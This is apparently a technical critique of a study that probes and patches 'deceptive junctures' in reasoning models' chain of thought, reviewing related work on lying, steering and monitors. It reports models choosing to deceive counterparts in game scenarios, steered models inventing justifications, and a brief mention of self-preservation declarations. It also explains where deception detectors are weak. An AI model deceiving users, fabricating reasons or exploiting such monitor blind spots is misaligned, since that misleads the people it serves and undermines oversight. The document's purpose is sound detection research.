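Training on four environments instead of one raises the combined features' scores by about 0.04 for deceptive junctures and about 0.06 for honest ones. For deceptive junctures, raw activations gain more on average (0.062) than attention does (0.035). This is what one would expect if a classifier with thousands of activations as input picks up accidental features of its training environment, and adding environments rules some of these out. For example, a classifier trained only on Bluff cannot distinguish "about to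 commit" from "about to commit to a card".

The gain may not come entirely from more variety, though. Four environments also supply about four times as many examples as one, and the paper doesn't describe a comparison with equal amounts of data. If the same number of sentences, spread over four environments, gave the same gain, we could attribute it to variety. Anyone who wants a better probe would then benefit more from building new environments than from sampling more traces from old ones.

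The drop is also fairly small. A classifier trained on only one task still ranks sentences in quite different tasks better than chance, for every model and both kinds of juncture. This is hard to explain by a chance resemblance between the held-out environment and one of the four training environments.

### What the averages hide

According to the paper's abstract, attention-based transition features "generalize out of distribution". They do in the sense that the classifiers score above chance in environments they weren't trained on, and this pattern repeats across four models. But the success is modest, since even with the highest score in the study, 0.755, a classifier ranks an ordinary sentence above a juncture about one time in four.

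Merrill and Srivastava do not report how well the classifiers score on new examples from the environments they were trained on, so it is unknown how much the change of environment lowers performance. If a classifier for R1-Distill Qwen-7B scored 0.95 on such examples, moving to a new environment would lower its score by about 0.2. If it scored only 0.78, transfer would be nearly complete, and the problem would lie in the features or the labels.

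The second possibility is plausible because the labels are noisy. A measured change of 0.32 counts as a juncture and one of 0.28 does not, although the standard error of these measurements can be as large as 0.10. Even a classifier given the true change at every sentence would get some of these cases wrong. The highest achievable AUROC is therefore below 1.0, but nobody has estimated it.

Comparisons of this kind are routine in research on distribution shift, meaning differences between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets that Merrill and Srivastava cite, pairs each score under shift with a score without it. On medical images, accuracy falls from 93.2% to 70.3% when the images come from a new hospital. For several datasets, *WILDS* also includes a comparison in which the model trains partly on data like the test data.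 If that model does well, the drop is due to the shift and not just to the new data being harder. The equivalent here would be to add some Car Sales traces to the training set and measure how much the Car Sales score rises.

The paper doesn't break the scores down by held-out environment either. A mean of 0.708 could come from five environments at about 0.71, or from four at 0.78 and one at 0.42, where the classifier would be worse than chance. Anyone planning to use a probe in a sixth environment would want to know which. *WILDS* includes a dataset of online comments on which a classifier is 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on its worst group of comments.

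The scores have standard errors, mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, but the paper doesn't state what they were calculated over. One score in the single-environment test is 0.692 with an error of 0.001. If that error were calculated over 20 pairs of environments, the scores for the individual pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, which is hard to believe for tasks as different as Bluff and Car Sales. The errors more likely come from repeated runs, in which case they don't measure how much scores vary between environments.

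Some of the missing individual scores would be unreliable anyway. For example, R1-Distill Qwen-14B has a deceptive juncture in 50 Offer Negotiation traces. If those traces supply nearly all the positive examples in that environment, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04 from sampling alone.

The "out of distribution" tests are limited in two further ways. The five environments differ in vocabulary and incentives, but each prompt assigns a role and a goal and asks for one action in a fixed format, so each trace leads up to a single choice from a short list. A probe might do worse on an agent that works through a long task and then writes a subtly misleading report. Merrill and Srivastava also write that the signatures transfer across model families and scales. They show that separate classifiers, each trained on one model, reach similar scores, but they report no test of a classifier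 trained on one model and applied to another.

### Late junctures and the missing position baseline

Junctures tend to come late in the trace, with the first deceptive one 57% to 67% of the way through on average. A classifier based only on a sentence's position, with higher scores for later sentences, might therefore beat chance in every environment without detecting any sign of commitment.

Several of the attention features contain information about a sentence's position in the trace. One is the grounding ratio that compares attention to the current sentence with attention to everything before it. If every sentence has 15 tokens and the current one always receives 40% of the attention, then at the fifth sentence the other 60% is spread over 60 earlier tokens, and the ratio is 0.73. At the fortieth, it is spread over 585 tokens, and the ratio is 0.96. The ratio rises only because there is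 more earlier text, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

The gap features have the same weakness. Min Gap subtracts the lowest earlier value, which tends to be lower when there are more earlier sentences. If a feature were pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average Min Gap would rise from 0.30 at the fifth sentence to about 0.48 at the fortieth, and its average Max Gap would fall from −0.30 to about −0.48. So the features at the top of the importance ranking would carry some information about position even if attention had nothing to do with commitment.

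Activations also indicate how far a model has got through its reasoning. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) fitted a linear regression to predict this progress on mathematics problems from final-layer activations, and it predicted well for both models they tried. One was R1-Distill Llama-8B, which Merrill and Srivastava also use, with activations from the same layer. Shifting the activations along the direction found by the regression shortened the reasoning, which suggests that the direction is related to how close the model is to finishing.

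Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) ran a similar experiment on three other models in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*. They divided each trace into tenths and trained linear probes to predict which tenth a token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probes may partly be detecting the token's position and the usual length of a trace, rather than any deeper signal of progress.

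To estimate how much position could explain, suppose that ordinary sentences are spread evenly over the trace and that a rule simply scores later sentences higher. A juncture 60% of the way through then outranks 60% of ordinary sentences. Over all junctures, the rule's AUROC equals their mean position. Merrill and Srivastava give the mean position of the first juncture for each model and environment, so we can average these over the five environments and compare the result with their best scores.

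| Model | Deceptive: later-is-higher rule | Deceptive: best classifier | Honest: later-is-higher rule | Honest: best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

On these assumptions, a sentence's position in the trace would account for between two fifths and three quarters of the deceptive classifiers' advantage over chance. It would account for most or all of the advantage for honest junctures in the three distilled models. The clear exception is GPT-OSS-20B, whose honest junctures come near the middle of the trace on average. A preference for late sentences would hardly help there, yet the best classifier reaches 0.73.

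The calculation may well exaggerate the problem. The search for junctures concentrates its tests around the largest jump in the deception rate, so many of the ordinary sentences with a measured change are close to a juncture, and position can't do much to distinguish the two. A classifier running on an unfinished trace would also have to estimate relative position, because the trace's final length isn't available. The number of sentences so far isn't enough for that estimate, because R1-Distill Llama-8B's traces average 27 sentences in Car Sales and 107 in Bluff.

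The near-chance scores of the word features are another hint that position may matter less than the table suggests. Common words accumulate as a trace gets longer, so word counts over the whole trace so far might indicate its length. However, TF-IDF software usually rescales each passage so that long and short ones are comparable, which would remove much of this information, and Merrill and Srivastava don't mention whether theirs did.

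They didn't run a classifier on position alone, which would have settled the matter. Jeong and colleagues ran one in their study of reasoning steps, and it identified the type of step with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, averaged over eight types, which shows how strong such a baseline can be. Their probes on internal states did considerably better than position on all three models, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen3-8B and 0.90 for Gemma4-31B. Jeong and colleagues also tested the probes separately within five position ranges, comparing steps only with others at similar positions, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91.

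The same checks would be easy to run for junctures, since Merrill and Srivastava are releasing the traces and the measured deception rates. A baseline could use the sentence's number, its length and the length of the trace so far. It should include sentence length because the grounding ratio averages attention over the tokens of the current sentence. If the last token attends mostly to its immediate neighbours, a short sentence will have a higher ratio than a long one simply because it is short. A stricter test would pair each juncture with an ordinary sentence from the same environment at about the same point in its trace, and measure how often the classifier ranks the juncture higher.

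## Changing attention heads selected in one environment

Even if the grounding ratio reliably rises at junctures, the rise may be a side effect of the decision. To find out whether part of a model contributes to a lie, researchers have to change that part and see whether the lie becomes less likely.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far prediction and influence can diverge in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They applied an existing truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of learned components called features, and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's weights and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both flipped 13% of the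 answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for matching the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%.

Merrill and Srivastava intervened on deceptive junctures. They looked for a small set of attention heads that support deceptive sentences in Bluff, then tested the same heads in the other environments.

### Choosing the heads

For each juncture, the researchers keep the reasoning up to that point and pair two sentences that could follow it. One is the deceptive sentence from the trace, and the other comes from a continuation of the same reasoning that ended honestly. In Bluff, the model might decide to pass off the seven as a five in the deceptive sentence and to play nothing in the other.

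The direct way to test a head is activation patching. The model processes the deceptive sentence, but the researchers replace the head's output at each token with its output at the corresponding token of the honest sentence. They then measure how much less likely the deceptive sentence has become. Repeating this for every head is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using a linear approximation:

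A = Σⱼ (zⱼᴴ − zⱼᴰ) · ∂m/∂zⱼᴰ

Here zⱼᴴ and zⱼᴰ are the head's outputs at the j-th token of the honest and deceptive sentences, and m is the negative average log-probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens, so a higher m means a less likely lie. For example, suppose a head outputs two numbers at a single token. The honest output is 0.4 higher on the first number and 0.1 lower on the second, and the derivatives are 0.5 and 1. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which corresponds to a drop of about 10% in the probability per token.

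The approximation can be poor because a derivative describes small changes, and replacing an output may be a large one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in Llama-3.1-8B. For the five most influential components, the average error was 20% of the range of true effects on one task and 53% on another. Attribution patching can also miss important heads. *AtP* (2024) identifies saturation as one cause. If a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change has little effect, so the estimate is near zero even when a full replacement would matter.

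These errors affect which heads Merrill and Srivastava chose, but not the reductions they report, because they measured those by actually patching the chosen heads. They patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, using Bluff examples reserved for selection, and stopped at the first set of heads that cut the probability per token by at least half. This gave 8 heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B (0.8% of the total), 64 in R1-Distill Qwen-14B (3.3%), 32 in R1-Distill Qwen-7B (4.1%) and 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). They then tested these sets unchanged on new Bluff examples and in other environments.

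### Reductions in Bluff and elsewhere

The reductions are in the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so they compound over a sentence. Halving this mean makes a 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely, and even a 10% reduction makes it about five times less likely. The controls are very important because almost any disturbance will lower the chance of one exact wording.

Two of the controls insert honest activations into the same number of randomly chosen heads. One draws these heads from the whole model, and the other from the same layers as the selected heads. A third control patches the selected heads with activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, averaged over ten of them. The last keeps the selected heads' own outputs but adds the average difference in activations between deceptive and honest sentences, which should push the model towards deception.

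| Model and test | Selected heads, honest activations | Random heads | Random heads, same layers | Selected heads, unrelated deceptive activations | Selected heads, push towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, Bluff | 57.6% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-7B, elsewhere | 52.8% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-14B, Bluff | 53.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-14B, elsewhere | 48.2% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
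| Llama-8B, Bluff | 45.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 34.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-8B, elsewhere | 30.7% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Bluff | 75.4% | 27.9% | 25.2% | 67.1% | 21.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, elsewhere | 77.3% | 28.8% | 31.4% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

"Elsewhere" is an average over the four other environments, or three for Qwen-7B. (The paper's text gives four for every model, but the caption to its results corrects this.) The standard errors for the selected heads outside Bluff are between 4.8 and 8.0 percentage points.

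Attention heads selected in Bluff are still useful in other environments. In every row, changing them has a much larger effect than changing random heads. The two Qwen models lose only about five points outside Bluff, while Llama-8B loses about fifteen.

But the comparison with random heads doesn't show that the selected heads have anything to do with deception. The ranking favours heads that strongly affect the next word, and some heads may do that in any sentence. Other evidence of shared heads has a similar weakness. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks the heads of seven models by how strongly they write to the model's internal state, once when the model agrees with a user's false claim and once when it lies on instruction. The two rankings correlate at 0.73 to 0.93, but part of that correlation may come from heads that write strongly whatever the task.

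### How much of the effect is specific to honesty

The control with unrelated deceptive activations is the best check on whether the selected heads suppress the lie only when they receive honest information. If so, activations from other lies should have little effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, they have nearly as much effect as honest activations outside Bluff, with a reduction of 69.1% compared with 77.3%. On the logarithmic scale, where effects add up across tokens, the unrelated lies produce 79% of the effect of honest activations, compared with 64% in Llama-8B, 35% in Qwen-14B and 28% in Qwen-7B.

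In GPT-OSS-20B, the push towards deception cuts a deceptive sentence's probability per token by 50.6% outside Bluff. Merrill and Srivastava argue that this push should not suppress such a sentence if the heads mainly carry the contrast between deception and honesty. The most likely explanation is that this model's 128 selected heads are sensitive to disturbance in general, and that much of the apparent transfer comes from this sensitivity. This would also explain why heads chosen for Bluff work slightly better elsewhere.

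The control may exaggerate how much of the effect is mere disruption. The unrelated lies come from different prompts and concern different cards, cars or job offers, so they bring in the wrong content as well as the wrong decision, whereas the honest sentence follows the same prefix. On the other hand, averaging ten sentences probably produces milder activations than any single sentence would, which could make the control too weak.

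Honest activations outperform unrelated deceptive ones in all eight rows, and the advantage mostly persists when the environment changes. It grows from 25.1 to 34.1 points in Qwen-7B and from 18.9 to 27.6 in Qwen-14B, stays at about 8 in GPT-OSS-20B, and falls from 11.3 to 9.7 in Llama-8B. This is decent evidence of something shared across environments in the two Qwen models, and weaker evidence in the other two.

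A better control would use a different deceptive sentence after the same prefix, such as "I'll put down the nine and call it a five." Activations from that sentence would reflect the same context and a dishonest decision, but favour different words. If they suppressed the original sentence as much as honest activations do, the heads would be helping to choose the next sentence, whether or not it was honest. Merrill and Srivastava do not report this test.

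The experiment also runs in only one direction, replacing deceptive activations with honest ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between breaking a behaviour, which shows that certain activations were necessary for it, and restoring it, which shows that they were sufficient. The experiment tests necessity. To test sufficiency, the researchers would have to insert the deceptive activations while the model processed the honest sentence, and see whether the lie became likely.

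### Steering the model as it writes

During patching, the researchers supply the deceptive sentence and measure the probability the model assigns to it, rather than having the model write its own text. That probability could fall sharply while the model remained just as likely to lie using different words, since "I'll claim the seven is a five" and "The seven can pass as a five" lead to the same play.

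Merrill and Srivastava therefore ran a small behavioural test on Qwen-7B. At each selected head, they calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive sentences in Bluff. They then added twice that difference to the head's output while the model wrote its next 50 tokens, a technique called steering. They tested this on ten prefixes per environment, each with a high deception rate and ending just before a deceptive juncture. The deception rate fell in every environment, from an average of 63.0% to 51.9%.

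So more than half of the continuations still ended in deception. Merrill and Srivastava regard the reduction as a lower bound, because the steering stops after 50 tokens and the model can return to its earlier plan. That does seem to happen when researchers edit the text. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, the idea it expressed often came back later in the trace. Declarations of self-preservation disappeared for good after about one to four attempts, but plans were harder to eliminate.

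A fall of 11 points might also have little to do with honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and added random noise to their activations. The noise flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Steering in random directions can have sizeable effects too. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the average fabrication score was 6.2 without steering and ranged from 3.1 to 11.8 across six random directions at the strongest setting. One direction meant to suppress fabrication lowered the score to 2.3 at the weakest setting but raised it to 35.8 at the strongest.

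Merrill and Srivastava describe a control that steers with a shuffled direction, but they don't report its result. Without that result, we can't tell how much of the reduction would have occurred if they had steered equally strongly in an arbitrary direction. They also don't report whether the steered text stayed coherent.

Earlier studies had larger effects on what models answered, though with simpler lies. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), patching 46 heads of a 70-billion-parameter model (0.9% of the total) with activations from honest runs brought its accuracy to 83% on factual questions it had been told to answer wrongly. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues set the outputs of 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 1,024 heads to zero, which made lies told on instruction about as rare as the model's ordinary factual errors. As evidence that this carries over to longer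 answers, they give an example in which the model was asked to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is. The unmodified model called him a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads set to zero, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

Even a large effect on a model's answers may not be an effect on its honesty. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 shared features, the model said "False" more often, but its accuracy did not improve. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

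### Whether shared heads would make a better probe

Even if the same heads support deception in several environments, they may not be the ideal place to train a probe, because a component can influence an outcome that a probe cannot predict well from its activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the count, though probes could recover little about the count from them.

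Steering can also transfer between settings where probes do poorly. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to make models mention hints planted in difficult science questions. In the largest of their three models, steering directions built from one type of hint worked about as well on other types. Probes trained to predict whether a model would mention the hint reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.70 on these questions. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between a probe's AUROC and the effect of steering, but they compared only four types of hint.

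Patching effects and classifier scores don't seem closely related in Merrill and Srivastava's results either. Outside Bluff, patching has its largest effect in GPT-OSS-20B and its smallest in Llama-8B, but the best classifiers for deceptive junctures score about 0.71 on both. The two experiments also use different quantities, since the classifiers' attention features summarise how all the heads distribute their attention, while patching replaces the outputs of a few heads.

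A more direct test would be to train one probe on the outputs of the heads selected in Bluff and another on the same number of random heads from the same layers, then try both in the other environments. If the probe on the selected heads predicted better, the patching results would help researchers decide where to look for a signal that transfers. Merrill and Srivastava report no such comparison.

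## Whether the signal marks deception or any decision

At a deceptive juncture, the model settles on a dishonest action. A classifier that recognises such junctures in a new environment may be detecting only the decision and not the dishonesty. If settling on any action changes a model's attention or activations in a characteristic way, a classifier trained on Bluff could detect that change and still work in Car Sales, where the model also makes a decision.

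The wording of the juncture sentences makes it plausible that the signal marks any decision, not only deceptive ones. "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is" could introduce an honest play or a lie. In a Maze Guide trace that Merrill and Srivastava give as an example, the model commits to misleading the explorer when it concludes that "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable". In an Investment Advisor example, it concludes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2". Only a reader who knows the maze or the products can tell that these choices are deceptive. The grounding ratio is even less informative about the choice, because it measures how much attention a sentence receives regardless of its content.

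The same attention features predict honest junctures about as well as deceptive ones. This is what one would expect if the features track decisions in general, but it doesn't prove that they do. The two kinds of juncture have separate classifiers, which could use the same feature in opposite ways. If a feature rose at deceptive junctures and fell at honest ones, both classifiers would score well, and the feature would distinguish the two kinds. Merrill and Srivastava's ranking of features can't rule this out, because it averages each feature's importance over both tasks and doesn't give the direction of its effect.

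About 2,000 of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces contain a deceptive juncture, and about 8,900 of its honest traces contain an honest one. If the signal marks any decision rather than deception specifically, a deception alarm based on it would go off at both kinds of juncture and be right less than one time in five.

### How each classifier treats the other kind of juncture

A classifier is trained to distinguish deceptive from honest junctures only if its training data include both, with different labels. Merrill and Srivastava define the positive examples for each classifier and then write that "remaining boundaries are negative". This could mean that honest junctures count as negatives for the deceptive classifier, or that only sentences that are neither kind of juncture do. On the second reading, the deceptive classifier is never trained or tested on an honest juncture.

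Even on the first reading, the AUROC would hardly show whether the classifier can tell them apart. GPT-OSS-20B has about 355,000 tested sentences. Suppose half of them have a tested neighbour, so that there is a change to measure. The 8,900 honest junctures would then make up about 5% of the negatives. If a classifier scored 0.71 against ordinary sentences but could do no better than guess between the two kinds of juncture, its overall AUROC would be

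0.95 × 0.71 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.70

Failing to recognise deception at all would therefore lower its score by about 0.01, less than the standard error of most of the scores reported for this model.

The patching experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. Honest activations suppressed the lie more than activations from unrelated lies did, so some heads probably carry information about whether the model decided to lie or be honest, at least in the two Qwen models, where the difference was large. But the classifiers don't use the outputs of those heads, and Merrill and Srivastava report no classifier trained to separate deceptive junctures from honest ones.

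### When ordinary decisions become detectable

Probes can detect decisions that have nothing to do with deception, sometimes before the model has written any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Linear probes were trained on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict this choice on two benchmarks. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and came close to 1.0 by the end. The choice predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

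A probe could score highly before the reasoning starts by detecting whether the prompt offers a tool that fits the request, rather than whether the model has already decided to call one. To test whether the early signal influences the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations that preceded tool calls and those that didn't, and steered the models along it. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction reversed none. The signal therefore seems to influence the decision, but the steering continued while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice was fixed at the start.

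Steered models often made up reasons for their new choice. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and 53 of those involved invented facts, settings or user intentions.

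This kind of early detection is impossible in Merrill and Srivastava's dataset. Each honest trace shares its prompt with a deceptive one, so the two have identical activations before the reasoning begins, and any probe must give both the same score at that point. A probe that works on these prompts, which can lead to either honesty or deception, may be of little use when the prompt already determines which one will follow.

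How early an answer can be detected also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, well before the text indicated it, whereas on GPQA-Diamond they started near chance and improved gradually.

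Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A gap near zero means the two rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The gaps for GPT-OSS-120B differed less, at 0.435 on the easy questions and 0.227 on the hard ones.

The probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU-Redux also worked on GPQA-Diamond, and further training on 20 GPQA-Diamond questions had negligible benefit. A signal that transfers between tasks can therefore concern an ordinary choice of answer. This transfer was easier than the one from Bluff to Car Sales, though, because both question sets use the same four answer letters.

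Some decisions become clearly detectable only at the end of the reasoning. In Mendi and Bent's *Why2Speak* (2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. Probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through scored about the same, at 0.64 to 0.68, while a probe at the end reached 0.976. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to give its decision without reasoning, a probe on the prompt reached 0.997, so the late rise isn't inevitable in this task.

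The late rise may partly reflect the text, because by the end of the reasoning the model may have written down what it is going to do. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point can recover information from the explanation the model has just produced. The experiment also used only 196 examples and four positions within the reasoning, so it can't show whether the decision formed in one sentence or over the whole last quarter.

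The same study gives reason to doubt that decision signals always transfer. Most of its probes used three-line versions of conversations. When Mendi and Bent took a probe trained on these and applied it to full conversations, it scored near chance, even though the decision was still whether to speak. The alternative explanation therefore holds only if there is a decision signal that looks similar in different settings.

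All three studies predict which option a model will choose, whereas a juncture classifier predicts that one outcome has just become much more likely. The closest evidence for this second kind of signal in ordinary reasoning is the commitment boundary described by Scalena and colleagues, the step at which an answer becomes fixed. Han, Kim and Jeon note in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) that this boundary can also be decoded from activations.

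### The final answer and the next word

A probe that seems to detect a decision may instead detect what the model is about to write. A model names several options while weighing them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, the probe can predict the answer correctly without detecting a decision.

To separate the candidate a model is about to mention from the answer it will give, Han and colleagues used puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes on the activations just before the model named a candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer. If the answer is Heron but the model first writes "Kestrel breaks the second rule", the first probe should predict Kestrel and the second Heron. They used only traces that ended correctly and named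 a wrong candidate before the right one.

| Model | Next candidate: accuracy | Guessing | Final answer: accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The guessing rate is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer option. For Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer there, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

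To check that the probe could have detected the final answer, the researchers added an artificial signal for it to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, this raised accuracy to 31.7% for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with the observed 22.1%. A general lack of sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain the low observed score, though the model might encode its answer in a form unlike the artificial signal.

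In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. Changing the model's next word can therefore have almost no effect on its eventual choice.

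The study also contains a counterexample, in which Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its final answer was much easier to predict than the next letter it mentioned. At the earlier of two layers, accuracy was 63 percentage points above always guessing the most common letter for the final answer, and 23 points above for the next letter. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe beat this baseline by 40 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

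Han and colleagues can't tell which change reversed the result, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed at once. They tried to run both models on both tasks, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the puzzles. So a probe can predict an answer by detecting a word the model is about to write in one setting, and something more like a decision in another.

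A commitment probe could have the same confusion. In Bluff, a model that ends up playing honestly may first write, "I could put down the seven and call it a five, but the opponent will probably challenge." A probe that responds to mentions of a dishonest action will give this reasoning a high score even though the model rejects the lie. The probe might also respond to signs that the model is about to stop reasoning and write its action.

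Merrill and Srivastava's labels reduce the risk that a classifier detects only the naming of an action, because a sentence that mentions a lie without changing the deception rate is a negative example. But commitment and the naming of an action often occur together, so a classifier could still reach an AUROC around 0.7 by detecting the naming. The poor transfer of word counts doesn't rule this out, because turning from general considerations to a specific action may affect attention similarly across environments, whatever words the model uses.

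Han and colleagues' method would work here too, because the 50 continuations from each tested sentence show both what the model tends to write next and how it ends up acting. Researchers could use the same activations to train one probe to predict whether the next sentence names a dishonest action and another to predict the juncture. Cases where the two predictions differ would be the informative ones, such as when the model considers a lie and then rejects it.

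### Reasoning makes models more honest

Decisions about honesty may also differ from other decisions in stability. Yuan and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the speaker for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for up to 64 sentences. Without reasoning, it favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honest choices more likely across several families of models, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

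To track how the model's answer changed, the researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence and had it answer immediately. They used cases where the model's answer without reasoning differed from its answer after reasoning; half changed from honest to deceptive and half the other way. Runs of consecutive honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones, and reasoning that ended in deception switched back and forth more often. An alarm triggered by the first deceptive answer would therefore often interrupt a model that would have ended up honest.

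These interrupted answers show what the model would choose if it stopped reasoning at that point, and they can drift towards honesty as it continues. Merrill and Srivastava's deception rate, by contrast, already accounts for the effect of the remaining reasoning, so it can't drift on average. A finding that reasoning increases honesty therefore doesn't imply that honest junctures should outnumber deceptive ones.

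Yuan and colleagues also tested whether another model could predict the decision from the reasoning text. They took traces from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, half ending in honest decisions and half in deceptive ones, and cut each off just before it revealed the decision, leaving about 1,000 words on average. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the decision correctly for roughly 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. They conclude that the reasoning is an unreliable guide to the decision, and note that it often reads like a balanced overview of pros and cons.

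Gemini's 53% detection rate from the text is better than chance because it rarely mistakes honest endings for deceptive ones. With 100 traces of each kind, it would correctly identify 53 deceptive endings and mislabel three honest ones, so about 95% of its "deceptive" labels would be right and its overall accuracy would be 75%. But it would miss the other 47 deceptive endings, which is a serious gap for a monitor. An internal signal could help to close that gap if it were specific to deception, but not if it marked decisions in general, because the monitor would still have to rely on the same ambiguous text to tell deceptive decisions from honest ones.

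These results are consistent with the human validation of the junctures. Workers usually predicted deception correctly when the snippet included the juncture sentence, but mostly found the outcome unclear when it stopped just before, which is closer to what Gemini saw. In both studies, readers often couldn't foresee a deceptive choice from the deliberation that led up to it.

The comparison is limited because workers saw only snippets from traces that ended deceptively, so there is no matching figure for honest endings, and because they could answer "unclear". The settings also differ, since the dilemmas present honesty and its drawbacks side by side, which invites a balanced discussion, while the card player, adviser and seller have goals that deception helps them reach.

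### Separating deception from commitment

The most direct test is to train a classifier only on junctures, with deceptive ones as positives and honest ones as negatives, and then test it in a held-out environment. A general sign of commitment could not separate the two classes, since every example is a commitment. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5, the features that transfer would probably reflect decisions in general. A score well above that would show that something specific to deceptive or honest decisions also transfers.

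Merrill and Srivastava already have the data for this, but it needs balancing. In Car Sales, about 1,050 of R1-Distill Qwen-7B's traces contain a deceptive juncture and about as many contain an honest one. In Maze Guide, about 2,000 contain a deceptive juncture and only 40 an honest one. Without balancing, a classifier could learn to label a juncture deceptive whenever the reasoning mentions a maze. The two kinds can also differ in position. In GPT-OSS-20B's Car Sales traces, the first honest juncture comes 34% of the way through on average, and the first deceptive one 48%. Each deceptive juncture should therefore be paired with an honest one from the same environment and about the same point in the reasoning.

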